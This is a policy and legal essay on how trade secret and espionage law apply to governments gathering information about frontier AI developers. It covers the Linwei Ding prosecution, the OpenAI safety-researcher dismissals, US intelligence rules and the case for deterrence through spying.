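People who receive a secret can be liable as well as those who take it. The civil definition of misappropriation includes acquiring a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that somebody obtained it by improper means. Disclosing or using the secret is a separate wrong. If an official hears a secret from an engineer, realises that the engineer had promised to keep it, and reports it to her ministry, she has disclosed it. Even an innocent recipient can become liable. If a developer emails a confidential file to an embassy by mistake, and the embassy uses the file after realising the mistake, the embassy has generally misappropriated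 the secret.

The two crimes differ mainly in intent. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) explains that for trade secret theft, the offender must know the theft will injure the secret's owner, while for economic espionage it is enough to intend to benefit a foreign government or one of its instrumentalities. The table gives the main differences and the penalties for individuals.

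| | Civil claim | Theft (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case | The owner | Federal prosecutors | Federal prosecutors |
| State of mind | Knew or had reason to know of the wrong | Knew of the wrong and intended the gain | Knew of the wrong, and intended or knew of the benefit |
| Who gains | Irrelevant | Anyone but the owner, economically | A foreign government, instrumentality or agent, in any way |
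| Expected harm to the owner | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | Damages and court orders | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |

An organisation convicted of economic espionage can be fined up to $10 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is higher. Under the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* (2021), that value includes the research costs the organisation avoided, which could be very large for a stolen frontier model.

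A "foreign instrumentality" is any organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates. This is broader than the test for whether a state-owned company has immunity from American courts, which requires direct majority ownership. In the Pangang case, described in Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, prosecutors accused a Chinese state-owned group of buying DuPont's process for making a white pigment. The group's state ownership was enough for the espionage charge but did not give it immunity. The Justice Department dropped the case in July 2026, a week into the trial, without explanation. It is much less clear whether a Chinese AI developer in which the state holds 1 percent and a board seat would qualify as a foreign instrumentality.

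### International, European and Chinese rules

Article 39 of the TRIPS agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, sets a minimum standard of protection for members, including the United States, the EU and China. They must let owners of secret information prevent others from acquiring, disclosing or using it "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". A footnote lists examples of such practices, including breach of contract, breach of confidence and inducing someone to commit either. It also covers people who acquire information and are grossly negligent in failing to know that it was obtained through such practices. Whether a duty about commercial practices restrains a spy agency is a question of international law.

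The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 defines a secret in nearly the same way as TRIPS and leaves criminal penalties to the member states. It allows people to study or take apart a product that is on public sale, or any other product they lawfully possess if they have no valid duty not to. Reverse engineering a product that is not on public sale can therefore be unlawful acquisition in the EU if a contract forbids it. Under the American definition, breaking such a contract is more clearly a contract dispute.

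The directive also protects people who reveal misconduct in the public interest, even if they tell someone other than an official. An employee who shows a journalist evidence of wrongdoing has more protection under this rule than under American trade secret law.

Chinese law prohibits much the same conduct, including theft, bribery, fraud and electronic intrusion, and China's Supreme People's Court treats reverse engineering and independent development as lawful. Civil cases are easier for the owner of the information than in the United States. Once the owner offers preliminary evidence that it protected the information and that the defendant infringed its rights, the defendant must prove that the information was not a trade secret.

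China's equivalent of the economic espionage offence, in force since March 2021, is broader than the American one. It covers stealing, buying or unlawfully providing trade secrets for any overseas institution, organisation or person. A Chinese engineer who sold training methods to a private American company could be guilty even if no government was involved. Chinese authorities can also change how they classify information. In 2009 they detained four employees of the mining company Rio Tinto and accused them of stealing state secrets about iron ore negotiations. They later reduced the accusation to stealing commercial secrets, and in 2010 a court sentenced the four to seven to fourteen years in prison for that offence and for taking bribes.

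### Photographs from the air

In March 1969, two photographers, Rolfe and Gary Christopher, took sixteen aerial photographs of a plant DuPont was building in Beaumont, Texas, to make methanol by a secret process. The plant had no roof yet, so an expert could have worked out parts of the process from the exposed equipment. The Christophers refused to name their client. They argued that they had flown in public airspace and had not trespassed or broken any promise.

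In *du Pont v. Christopher* (1970), a federal appeals court let DuPont's lawsuit go ahead, holding that a method can be improper under Texas law even if it involves no crime or breach of confidence. DuPont had taken reasonable precautions on the ground, and the court said a temporary roof over the whole site would have been very expensive protection against a "school boy's trick". A competitor could still have lawfully worked out the process through its own research or by studying the finished product. The court objected to a competitor avoiding that work by taking the process from DuPont while DuPont was trying to keep it secret.

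Dow Chemical lost a similar argument sixteen years later. After Dow refused to allow a second inspection of its plant in Midland, Michigan, the Environmental Protection Agency, without a warrant, hired a commercial photographer to take pictures from as low as 1,200 feet. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that this was not a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people and businesses against unreasonable searches. The Court reasoned that the open parts of a large industrial site were visible from public airspace and that the camera was a standard one for mapmaking. Dow pointed out that trade secret law would have stopped a competitor from doing the same. The Court replied that the agency wanted the pictures to regulate Dow, not to compete with it, and that rules on unfair competition do not define a constitutional right.

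*du Pont* was about fairness between businesses, while *Dow* dealt with protecting citizens from their own government. A foreign ministry cannot rely directly on *Dow* because it has no authority to regulate an American plant and may own a competitor of the company it photographs. Federal trade secret law exempts the lawful activities of American federal, state and local governments, but not those of foreign governments.

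Foreign governments are nevertheless fairly safe from trade secret claims when they buy commercial satellite images of data centres. In 1986 the Supreme Court suggested that satellite surveillance might need a warrant because the technology was not generally available. Today anyone can buy images sharp enough to show individual cooling fans, so a developer would struggle to argue that what they show is secret.

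A half-built data centre with an unusual internal layout would resemble DuPont's plant more closely. A developer could argue that it cannot reasonably cover a site of that size during construction. A government could reply that every builder now knows satellites pass overhead. The government could also cite the federal definition of improper means, which excludes any lawful means of acquisition, and note that the Christophers' flight was otherwise lawful. But the economic espionage statute lists photographing a secret "without authorization" as one way of committing the offence. No American court seems to have settled how these rules apply to satellites.

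### Copying a public database

Compulife, a Florida software company, keeps a database of life insurance premiums. Insurers' rates are available elsewhere, but Compulife's way of combining them is valuable, and the company protects the database. Anyone could get free quotes on its public website by entering an age and a few other details. A competitor hired someone who used an automated program to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days, covering every combination of details for two postal codes. The competitor then used this data for its own quotes.

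The trial judge in *Compulife v. Newman* ruled that using a machine to collect quotes from Compulife's database could not be misappropriation because each quote was public. In 2020, the appeals court disagreed. It accepted that Compulife had let anyone look up as many quotes as a person could manage, but held that collecting them on a scale only a machine could achieve might amount to taking the protected database, even if no single quote was secret. The court compared this to *du Pont*, where the secret was also exposed to view but hard to take without unusual effort. It sent the case back for a new decision, and in 2024 it upheld a finding of misappropriation.

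*Compulife* does not make automated collection improper in general. A ministry that gathers every job advertisement on a developer's website does not take a secret database, because the developer published all the advertisements. The ruling is more relevant where a company lets people see small pieces of something but protects the whole, as with a closed AI model that answers one question at a time. A developer could cite the ruling to argue that distillation takes a secret, and the copier would reply that studying a product's outputs is reverse engineering. An ordinary evaluation would carry little risk of such a claim because it needs far fewer answers.

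### The case of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described the infrastructure for training large models rather than the models themselves. They covered Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a specialised network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

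While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, and then founded another, Zhisuan, without telling Google about either. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that described Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

Prosecutors charged Ding with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of trade secret. Ding asked the judge, Vince Chhabria, to dismiss the espionage counts, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored the theft. Chhabria refused in April 2025. According to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025), he ruled that the statute requires neither sponsorship nor an actual handover, and that the benefit to a foreign government can be strategic or reputational as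 well as economic. But he doubted two of the prosecutors' theories, which relied on Ding's knowledge of China's national AI plans, because Ding might only have been trying to profit from those plans.

Ding's defence argued at trial that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). The jury convicted him on all fourteen counts in January 2026.

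Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June. In an order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), he found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files. On 20 August he acquitted Ding of economic espionage.

The acquittal depended on dates. Ding had finished uploading the files by the time he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai in late 2023. His application promised to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to an international level. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria thought the evidence suggested only that by September to December 2023 Ding intended "to make money off the Chinese government". Ding also downloaded the files to his own computer that December, but Chhabria told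 prosecutors at a hearing that they had not presented the download to the jury as a theft, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*.

To convict Ding of espionage, prosecutors needed to show that when he took the files, he meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew he would. Chhabria had already decided that Ding need not have been working for anyone, so The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* overstates what the law requires when it summarises the ruling as a failure to prove that he was working for China. If Ding had later given the files to a ministry, prosecutors could have charged the handover separately.

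On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay about $189,000 in restitution and a fine. Mint reports a fine of $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the amount as $2,500. Ding is appealing against his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing against the espionage ruling.

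On 19 October, without waiting for the appeals, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies, including MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had bought a stake in Zhisuan. The department accused Zhisuan of having "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" a significant theft. To impose sanctions on those grounds, officials do not have to convince a jury or show any benefit to a foreign government. They had first used a 2023 law on stolen intellectual property that February, against a Russian broker and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). China's commerce ministry responded that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*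 (2026).

### Hiring people for what they know

If Ding had left Google with only his experience and used it to build a better computing cluster in Shanghai, he would not have broken trade secret law. Employees may take their general skill and knowledge to a new job, which courts distinguish from specific information that belongs to the old employer, such as the design of a particular chip or the settings of an unreleased model.

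The distinction is easy to draw when someone copies files. Anthony Levandowski downloaded thousands of files from Google's self-driving car project before he left, and later worked for Uber. Prosecutors argued that he "took a trade secret on his way out the door", according to the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced*, and a judge sentenced him to eighteen months in prison. Peter Kim, an engineer at the chip company Broadcom, took documents and consulted them while working for a Chinese start-up. He was sentenced to eight months, according to the Justice Department's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*.

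Secrets carried in memory are much harder to police. A researcher who has helped train a frontier model knows which data mixtures worked and which expensive experiments failed. Knowledge of failures can be a trade secret too, because it saves a competitor from repeating them. Yet she can hardly forget those failures when she plans experiments for a new employer, and her colleagues there may never learn why she rejected an idea. She discloses a secret if she recites her old company's exact settings, but she is using her own skill if she merely has good judgement about what to try, and many real conversations fall between the two.

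American law tends to favour employees' freedom to change jobs. A federal court cannot bar someone from taking a job merely because of what she knows, and California, where several leading AI developers are based, refuses to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor.

A foreign government may therefore recruit experts openly and pay them well, and much of what it gains will be lawful. It may not recruit someone on condition that she brings unpublished material with her. A talent programme may ask applicants what they can build, but asking for their employer's design documents would be inducing a breach of confidence. Export controls may still prevent some moves that trade secret law permits.

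### Conference talks and paid calls

A public conference talk is one of the safest human sources. If a developer approves a presentation, it has given up any secrecy in the slides, and officials in the audience may write down everything. Private conversation afterwards is less safe because the speaker usually remains bound by a confidentiality agreement. An official may ask for the speaker's opinion of published work, but pressing for an unreleased model's training compute invites the speaker to breach that agreement.

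The same test applies to the paid calls that consultancies such as Capvision arrange with specialists. The fee alone does not make a call improper, since the client may be buying only the specialist's time and judgement. A former chip engineer can explain why large clusters fail without discussing her old employer's unpublished plans. But a duty of confidence usually continues after someone leaves a company, and paying for a secret can amount to bribery. Clients who know the specialist's employment history often have reason to know which answers would breach that duty.

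Consultancies commonly tell their specialists not to reveal confidential information. This warning helps an honest client, but it would not protect one who ignored it and kept asking. In China, a call with a specialist may also break the Counter-Espionage Law, even if it reveals no company's secret.

### Reporting wrongdoing to officials

Section 1833(b) protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or, directly or indirectly, to a federal, state or local official, if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also protects people who disclose a secret in a court filing made under seal. Contractors and consultants have the same immunity as employees. The immunity does not excuse unlawful access to the material.

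"Federal, state or local" refers to American government, so an Anthropic employee could use this section to tell California's attorney general about a suspected crime, but not to tell the British government. The section also doesn't cover a report that a model is dangerous unless the employee suspects a breach of law. California's SB 53 partly fills that gap by letting employees who manage the most serious risks warn the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company of a catastrophic danger.

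Telling a foreign government a trade secret could lead to a more serious charge, economic espionage, than telling a competitor. Economic espionage requires no intent to harm the owner, and Chhabria read the word "benefit" broadly. An employee who gave UK AISI secret details of a dangerous model, hoping to protect the public, would arguably know she was benefiting a foreign government. Prosecutors might well decline such a case, but she could not count on that. The developer's consent would remove the problem, which is one reason UK AISI works by agreement.

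### The dismissals at OpenAI

Nonprofit evaluators are not officials either, and confidentiality can cause conflict even when a company has invited them in. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, OpenAI said on 1 October 2026 that it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information, partly in work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. They were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on AI safety.

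Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details. He maintained that talking to METR was his job, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research. Balesni worked with other companies on preserving researchers' ability to monitor AI models, and the three fired researchers said in a letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

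OpenAI rejected this account and denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the three had violated clear policies and that its investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published".

*The Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI suspected the three fired safety researchers of passing details of its internal model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, partly in disappearing messages. OpenAI had begun looking for a leak after a September article about the design of its Astra model. The three denied breaking any rules, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

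The two accounts would have different legal consequences. Unpublished model designs are probably trade secrets, and section 1833(b) does not protect someone who gives them to an independent researcher. Material with the sensitive details removed may contain no trade secrets. If the company told an employee to work with an evaluator, much depends on what it allowed the employee to share. OpenAI has not published the evidence, and there is no public sign that it has sued the three or that prosecutors have charged them. A company can dismiss someone for breaking a policy much stricter than trade secret law.

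The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* called this an important early test of OpenAI's intentions and warned that the dismissals would discourage others from speaking, whatever the truth behind them.

### Which acts are lawful?

The table applies American trade secret law to acts by a foreign government or its contractor. "Lawful" means only that the act would not misappropriate a trade secret. Contracts, export controls or another country's laws may still forbid it.

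| Act | Classification | Deciding element |
|---|---|---|
| Buying satellite images of a finished data centre | Lawful | The outside of the building is not secret, and anyone can buy the images |
| Commissioning aerial photographs of an unfinished site to learn a secret design | Disputed | *du Pont* treats this as improper for a competitor, but the federal definition excludes lawful means |
| Downloading an open-weight model and studying how it works | Lawful | Reverse engineering of a published product |
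| Buying access to a closed model and grading its answers | Lawful | The developer sells those answers, and the test does not reproduce the model |
| Collecting so many public answers or records that they reproduce a protected whole | Disputed | Scale, under *Compulife*, against the right to reverse engineer |
| Taking notes at a public conference talk | Lawful | The developer has given up secrecy in what it approved for presentation |
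| Hiring a former employee for her general skill | Lawful | Skill belongs to the employee |
| Hiring her on condition that she brings unpublished training settings | Unlawful | Inducing a breach of confidence |
| Paying a former employee to discuss her old company's plans | Disputed | Whether her duty covers the answers, and whether the buyer had reason to know |
| Receiving a secret from an employee who wants to expose a danger | Disputed | The immunity covers only American officials, but the facts revealed may not be a trade secret |
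| Persuading an embedded evaluator to reveal redacted passages | Unlawful | The evaluator owes a duty of secrecy |
| Buying model weights from someone known to have stolen them | Unlawful | Knowing receipt of a stolen secret |

Using a contractor does not change these classifications. A ministry that avoids asking where a report came from may still have reason to know if the report contains figures that only an insider could supply. In practice the contractor runs the greater risk, because it may have American offices, staff and bank accounts that courts can reach, while officials may have immunity or never enter the United States.

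## Espionage between states and the rule against commercial theft

Almost every government punishes foreign spies while sending its own abroad. A Chinese intelligence officer who bribed an engineer in San Francisco for a model's weights would commit a serious crime under American law, as would an American officer under Chinese law for doing the same in Beijing. But no general treaty forbids states from spying on each other in peacetime, so a court can jail a spy even though the government that sent him may not have broken international law.

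### Does peacetime spying break international law?

The Tallinn Manual 2.0, published in 2017, is the best-known attempt to explain how international law applies to computer operations. Its nineteen experts worked at the invitation of CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, and their conclusions are not binding. Under Rule 32, quoted in CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage*, peacetime cyber espionage does not break international law in itself, but "the method by which it is carried out might do so". For example, if spies accidentally shut down a hospital while copying its files, their government might be responsible for the shutdown. Most of the experts thought that an operation does not become legal just because it is espionage, but a minority thought that espionage could excuse some acts that would otherwise be illegal.

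The US government bases its position on what states do. In 2020 Paul Ney, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, noted that no treaty prohibits espionage and that many states practise it. He concluded that it is not prohibited by customary law either, which consists of rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. In 2021 the US government added that entering computers in another country without consent does not always break international law, but could in certain circumstances.

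The legal scholar Russell Buchan disagrees. He argues that a state has sovereignty, or exclusive authority, over its territory, so entering servers there without permission violates that sovereignty even if the intruder only copies files. He also thinks that Ney's kind of evidence proves little, because states spy in secret, seldom claim a right to do it, and complain when they are the victims. Buchan is persuasive on this last point, but the absence of a right to spy does not prove that a prohibition exists. Few governments have pressed for one, presumably because they want to keep spying.

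The dispute affects how a victim may respond. A state that has suffered a breach of international law may take countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts allowed in order to make the other side stop. If spying is not a breach, the victim can respond only with unfriendly but legal acts, such as expelling diplomats. The victim must also establish who was responsible. CCDCOE's *Scenario 09*, a worked case in which unknown hackers target the trade secrets of high-tech companies, first examines when a state is responsible for what the hackers did.

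CCDCOE reports that, in the prevailing opinion, general international law treats stealing from a company the same as other spying. The TRIPS agreement requires World Trade Organization members to protect trade secrets against dishonest commercial practices, but there is no consensus that this duty covers a foreign intelligence service. It is also unclear whether the company could sue the spying state in a national court. Two Swedish lawyers, Erica Häger and Carolina Dackö, argue that it should be able to, because a state that takes intellectual property is acting like a business, and businesses have no immunity.

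### The American rule

The United States promotes a narrower rule, under which a state may collect a foreign company's secrets to protect national security but not to help its own companies compete. The distinction became important to Washington in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how widely the National Security Agency (NSA) spied, just as American officials were complaining about Chinese theft of industrial designs.

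President Obama put the rule in writing in Presidential Policy Directive 28, issued in January 2014. The directive covered signals intelligence, meaning the interception of communications and other electronic data. Under a footnote, some economic purposes, such as detecting sanctions violations, did not count as seeking a competitive advantage.

In September 2015, while the United States was considering sanctions on Chinese companies, Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support online theft of intellectual property for commercial gain. That November the G20, which includes both countries, agreed that no state should steal trade secrets online "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Both are political promises, with no inspectors or penalties to enforce them.

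The current American rule is in the White House's *Executive Order 14086*, which President Biden signed in October 2022. Under the order, collecting foreign trade secrets "to afford a competitive advantage to United States companies" is not a legitimate objective. American agencies may collect them only to protect the national security of the United States or of an ally or partner. On the same day, Biden revoked most of the 2014 directive, including its version of the rule.

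The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates American intelligence, published the agencies' procedures for following the order (ODNI, 2023). The order was still in force in September 2025, when staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examined those procedures in *Review of Policies and Procedures Implementing Enhanced Safeguards for U.S. Signals Intelligence* (PCLOB, 2025). A president could revoke the order at any time, but its safeguards support an agreement that lets companies transfer personal data from the EU to the United States, so revoking it would put those transfers at risk and be hard to hide.

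The order lists twelve objectives that can justify interception, none of which mentions AI. The president may add objectives, and may keep the additions secret if publishing them would endanger national security. A private AI developer might count as an entity that a foreign government controls, or as a foreign organisation that poses "a current or potential threat to the national security". The second category is broad enough to cover almost any company whose model is good at hacking.

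Under the order, American agencies must consider less intrusive sources, including diplomatic and public ones, before intercepting anything, and must give those sources priority where feasible and appropriate. If testing a released model or examining a satellite image would answer the question, officials are supposed to do that first. The order does not apply to human spies, so it does not restrict an officer who recruits an engineer.

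### Were the 2015 promises kept?

At first, Chinese hacking of companies seemed to fall. In June 2016, the American security company FireEye reported a sharp drop in successful intrusions by 72 groups that it believed were based in China or worked for Chinese interests. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise to Obama, and FireEye gave other possible reasons for it, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and American pressure.

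Any improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China was well outside the bounds of the agreement. A month later the American and British governments blamed a group linked to China's Ministry of State Security for a long hacking campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems. Britain said the campaign broke both the G20 commitment and a separate promise China had made to Britain in 2015. China denied the accusations.

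Violations are hard to prove because the promises depend on intent. If a state steals the design of an aircraft engine, it can say it wanted to assess a military threat, and the victim would have to trace the design into a competitor's factory to show otherwise. Outsiders can't easily check American behaviour either, because they would need to know what the NSA collected and what American companies later received.

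A government can also help its companies without giving them any secrets. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, wrote in 2000 that the United States had spied on European companies because they paid bribes to win contracts. When it caught a company bribing, he said, American officials told the foreign government awarding the contract, not the American competitor. The American company might then win the contract without knowing why. Woolsey argued that the United States had only stopped others from cheating, and the 2014 footnote reflects similar thinking.

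### What governments say they collect

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) directs several agencies to "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects", but does not specify who should receive it. It also calls for regular comparisons of how far the national security establishments of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI, which is a different question from how good a developer's best model is.

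In June 2026 the White House issued two further directives, which focus more on protecting American models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14409 makes it policy to work with companies to protect American intellectual property from adversaries. The order also authorizes the NSA to decide when a model is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Developers may then submit such a model for government review before release.

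The second directive, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, replaced a 2024 Biden memorandum, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. It directs agencies to work more closely with AI companies and to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). It also bans using advanced AI for unauthorised or unlawful surveillance, so agencies must still consult older rules, such as Executive Order 14086, to determine which surveillance is lawful.

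Other countries' laws openly give spies economic purposes. Britain's Intelligence Services Act of 1994 allows MI6 to act in the interests of the country's economic well-being, though a later law permits interception warrants on that ground only when national security is also involved. French law lets the intelligence services collect information to defend or promote France's major economic, industrial and scientific interests. China's National Intelligence Law lists sustainable economic and social development among the interests intelligence work should support.

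These laws do not necessarily contradict the G20 promise, because a French official could study a foreign AI developer to shape industrial policy without giving anything to a French company. But the laws make it easier to argue that helping a national industry is a proper job for spies. The American rule also suits the United States, whose companies already lead in most advanced technologies. A government whose companies are behind has more to gain from theft, and may sincerely regard catching up as a matter of security.

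### When a security fact is also a product plan

Suppose American intelligence discovers that a Chinese developer can train a model with half the compute it used to need. Officials have a good security reason to want this information, because powerful Chinese models may arrive sooner than expected and export controls on chips may achieve less. But an American developer that learned the method could halve the cost of its next training run. Officials could at least try to separate a stolen aircraft engine's military performance figures from the factory's production methods, but security analysts and a commercial developer would need the same few pages describing a training method.

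Officials might be able to use the word "commercially" in Executive Order 14086 to avoid the rule. The Action Plan opens with a statement by Trump calling American technological dominance a national security imperative. An official who accepts this could claim that passing the method to an American developer serves security and that any profit is a side effect. If that argument is valid, the rule forbids almost nothing in AI. Beijing could make the same argument, so Washington would have little basis for complaining about Chinese theft if it read the order this loosely.

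The order limits the purposes for which agencies may collect trade secrets, but its rules on sharing information deal with personal information. An agency could collect the training method for a legitimate reason, and a different official could later decide to give it to a company. The order does not expressly forbid this, though the agencies' own procedures may restrict it.

Governments also invest in or buy from some of the companies that would benefit. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, owns shares in the French developer Mistral, and the Abu Dhabi state-backed fund MGX has invested in OpenAI. Chinese state bodies hold 1 percent of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary. A part-owner makes money if the company's next model is better, and an army that depends on a supplier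 wants the supplier to improve. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the US government as no longer controlling the core technology and trying instead to shape its relations with the firms. Officials therefore have a constant reason to stay on good terms with those firms.

Even a warning may help a company compete. If officials tell OpenAI that a Chinese rival will soon have a model that can find flaws in OpenAI's systems, the company can strengthen its defences, but it also learns that the ability is within reach and may move researchers to work on it. The table lists possible limits on what officials share. No government is known to have adopted them.

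| What officials learn | Why they need it | How a domestic developer could profit | What they could tell developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign internal model can break into well-defended networks | To prepare hospitals and power companies | It learns that the ability is achievable | Which defences to strengthen |
| A new training method halves the compute a model needs | To revise forecasts and export controls | It can copy the method | Nothing |
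| A foreign developer plans to release a model in March | To have testers ready | It can bring its own launch forward | Nothing |
| A foreign service has copied an American developer's weights | To limit the damage | Very little | Everything the victim needs to respond |

### Keeping spies and industry apart

Investment banks that both advise on mergers and trade shares face a similar problem. They keep the advisers' information away from the traders, record who has seen it, and check trades for signs of a leak. A government would need similar controls between the people who read foreign intelligence on AI and the people who fund, buy from or promote AI companies.

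It could require analysts to write down the security question before anyone collects a trade secret, and to answer only that question. A report for the president could say that a Chinese developer will probably match a certain American model by June, without explaining how. The analysts would keep the training method in a restricted file. If officials had to warn industry, a separate security office could send the same text to every affected company at the same time. This would stop officials from favouring one American developer over another, but American developers as a group could still gain on a foreign one.

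The government would also need rules for people who change jobs. An analyst who has read a company's training method would still know it if she joined a competitor, so she might have to wait a year or two before working for any AI company. The rules could also deny access to the restricted files to officials who own shares in AI companies or recently worked for one, and to the technology executives whom the US Army commissioned as part-time officers.

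American arrangements go partly in the opposite direction. Under the Action Plan, CAISI is to collaborate with other bodies on foreign intelligence and help American developers protect their work against hackers and disloyal staff. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, now also decides which American models deserve a government review. Combining foreign intelligence with domestic work makes some sense, because someone who knows what foreign spies want is well placed to advise the companies they target. But the same few people could end up knowing the secrets of both foreign and American developers.

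The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is not addressed to the Commerce Department, the part of government most clearly responsible for helping American business. This is a small sign of separation between national security work and commercial interests, but the memorandum's closer partnerships with AI companies suggest the opposite.

Strict separation would make the intelligence worse. The people best able to tell whether a foreign training method matters mostly work for frontier developers, and an analyst who cannot consult them may misjudge it. A government could hire its own experts, as UK AISI has done, or consult academics who agree not to work for a developer for some time. Both would cost money, and neither group would know the newest methods as well as the developers' staff who currently use them.

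An auditor with access to both the intelligence files and the warnings sent to companies could check whether the separation worked. The American order already requires a civil liberties officer to assess intelligence priorities against its prohibitions. If the intelligence director disagrees with the assessment, the president sees both views. But this check happens before collection, so it would not catch a later leak to industry. A foreign government could not see the auditor's work and would have no strong reason to trust it.

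### Does spying make rivalry safer?

Some strategists think governments should welcome a certain amount of spying. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make the best-known argument for this in AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the danger that a single state might try to dominate the world with AI. If it succeeded, its rivals would be at its mercy, and if it lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger. They argue that rivals would therefore rather disable the project than wait, and that each state, knowing this, has reason not to start one. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

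The threat works only if rivals can see what a project is doing. A government that knows little may ignore a dangerous project or attack a harmless one, such as a data centre that only answers customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues note that rumours alone can cause fear, so they list espionage and agreed verification among the ways to make the standoff more stable. They would prefer states to gain access through inspections as well, so that no state has to rely on spies alone when deciding whether to attack.

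The Cold War offers some support. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs showed in 1961 that it had very few. Other spying made matters worse. In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, told its officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who secretly worked for Britain, officers sent alarming reports that they did not believe themselves, because Moscow expected such reports. But Gordievsky also told London how frightened the Soviet leaders were, which helped persuade Western leaders to be more careful.

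So spying calms governments when the truth is less frightening than the rumour, which may not be the case in AI. Suppose a spy correctly reports that a rival's internal model has begun to do most of the rival's research. The spy's government will be less surprised later, but it may decide to speed up its own work or to attack while it still can. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that fear of such an attack should have stopped the rival earlier. But the rival would have to know in advance how much progress its enemies will tolerate, and no government has stated that limit.

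Spies may also go beyond gathering information about progress and steal a model's weights, which gives its abilities to another state and creates a second copy that criminals might steal. Hendrycks and colleagues put spying on a developer's staff and facilities at the bottom of their scale of hostile acts, and the theft of weights one level higher, alongside secret sabotage. They also want strong security to keep weights away from terrorists.

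Barnett and Scher doubt that developers can make their security strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, yet weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and interfere with it. A capable criminal group might exploit the same weaknesses as a state, and defences that stopped the group might also shut out the states whose knowledge was supposed to keep the peace.

A developer that discovers an intruder also cannot easily tell what he came for. The access he used to read about a training run might have let him damage it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe espionage as the way a state finds out what to sabotage. They suggest that governments agree beforehand which acts are more serious, so that nobody mistakes a minor one for the start of a war. But states usually deny their spying, and a government that denies being in the network cannot credibly explain that it was only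 gathering information.

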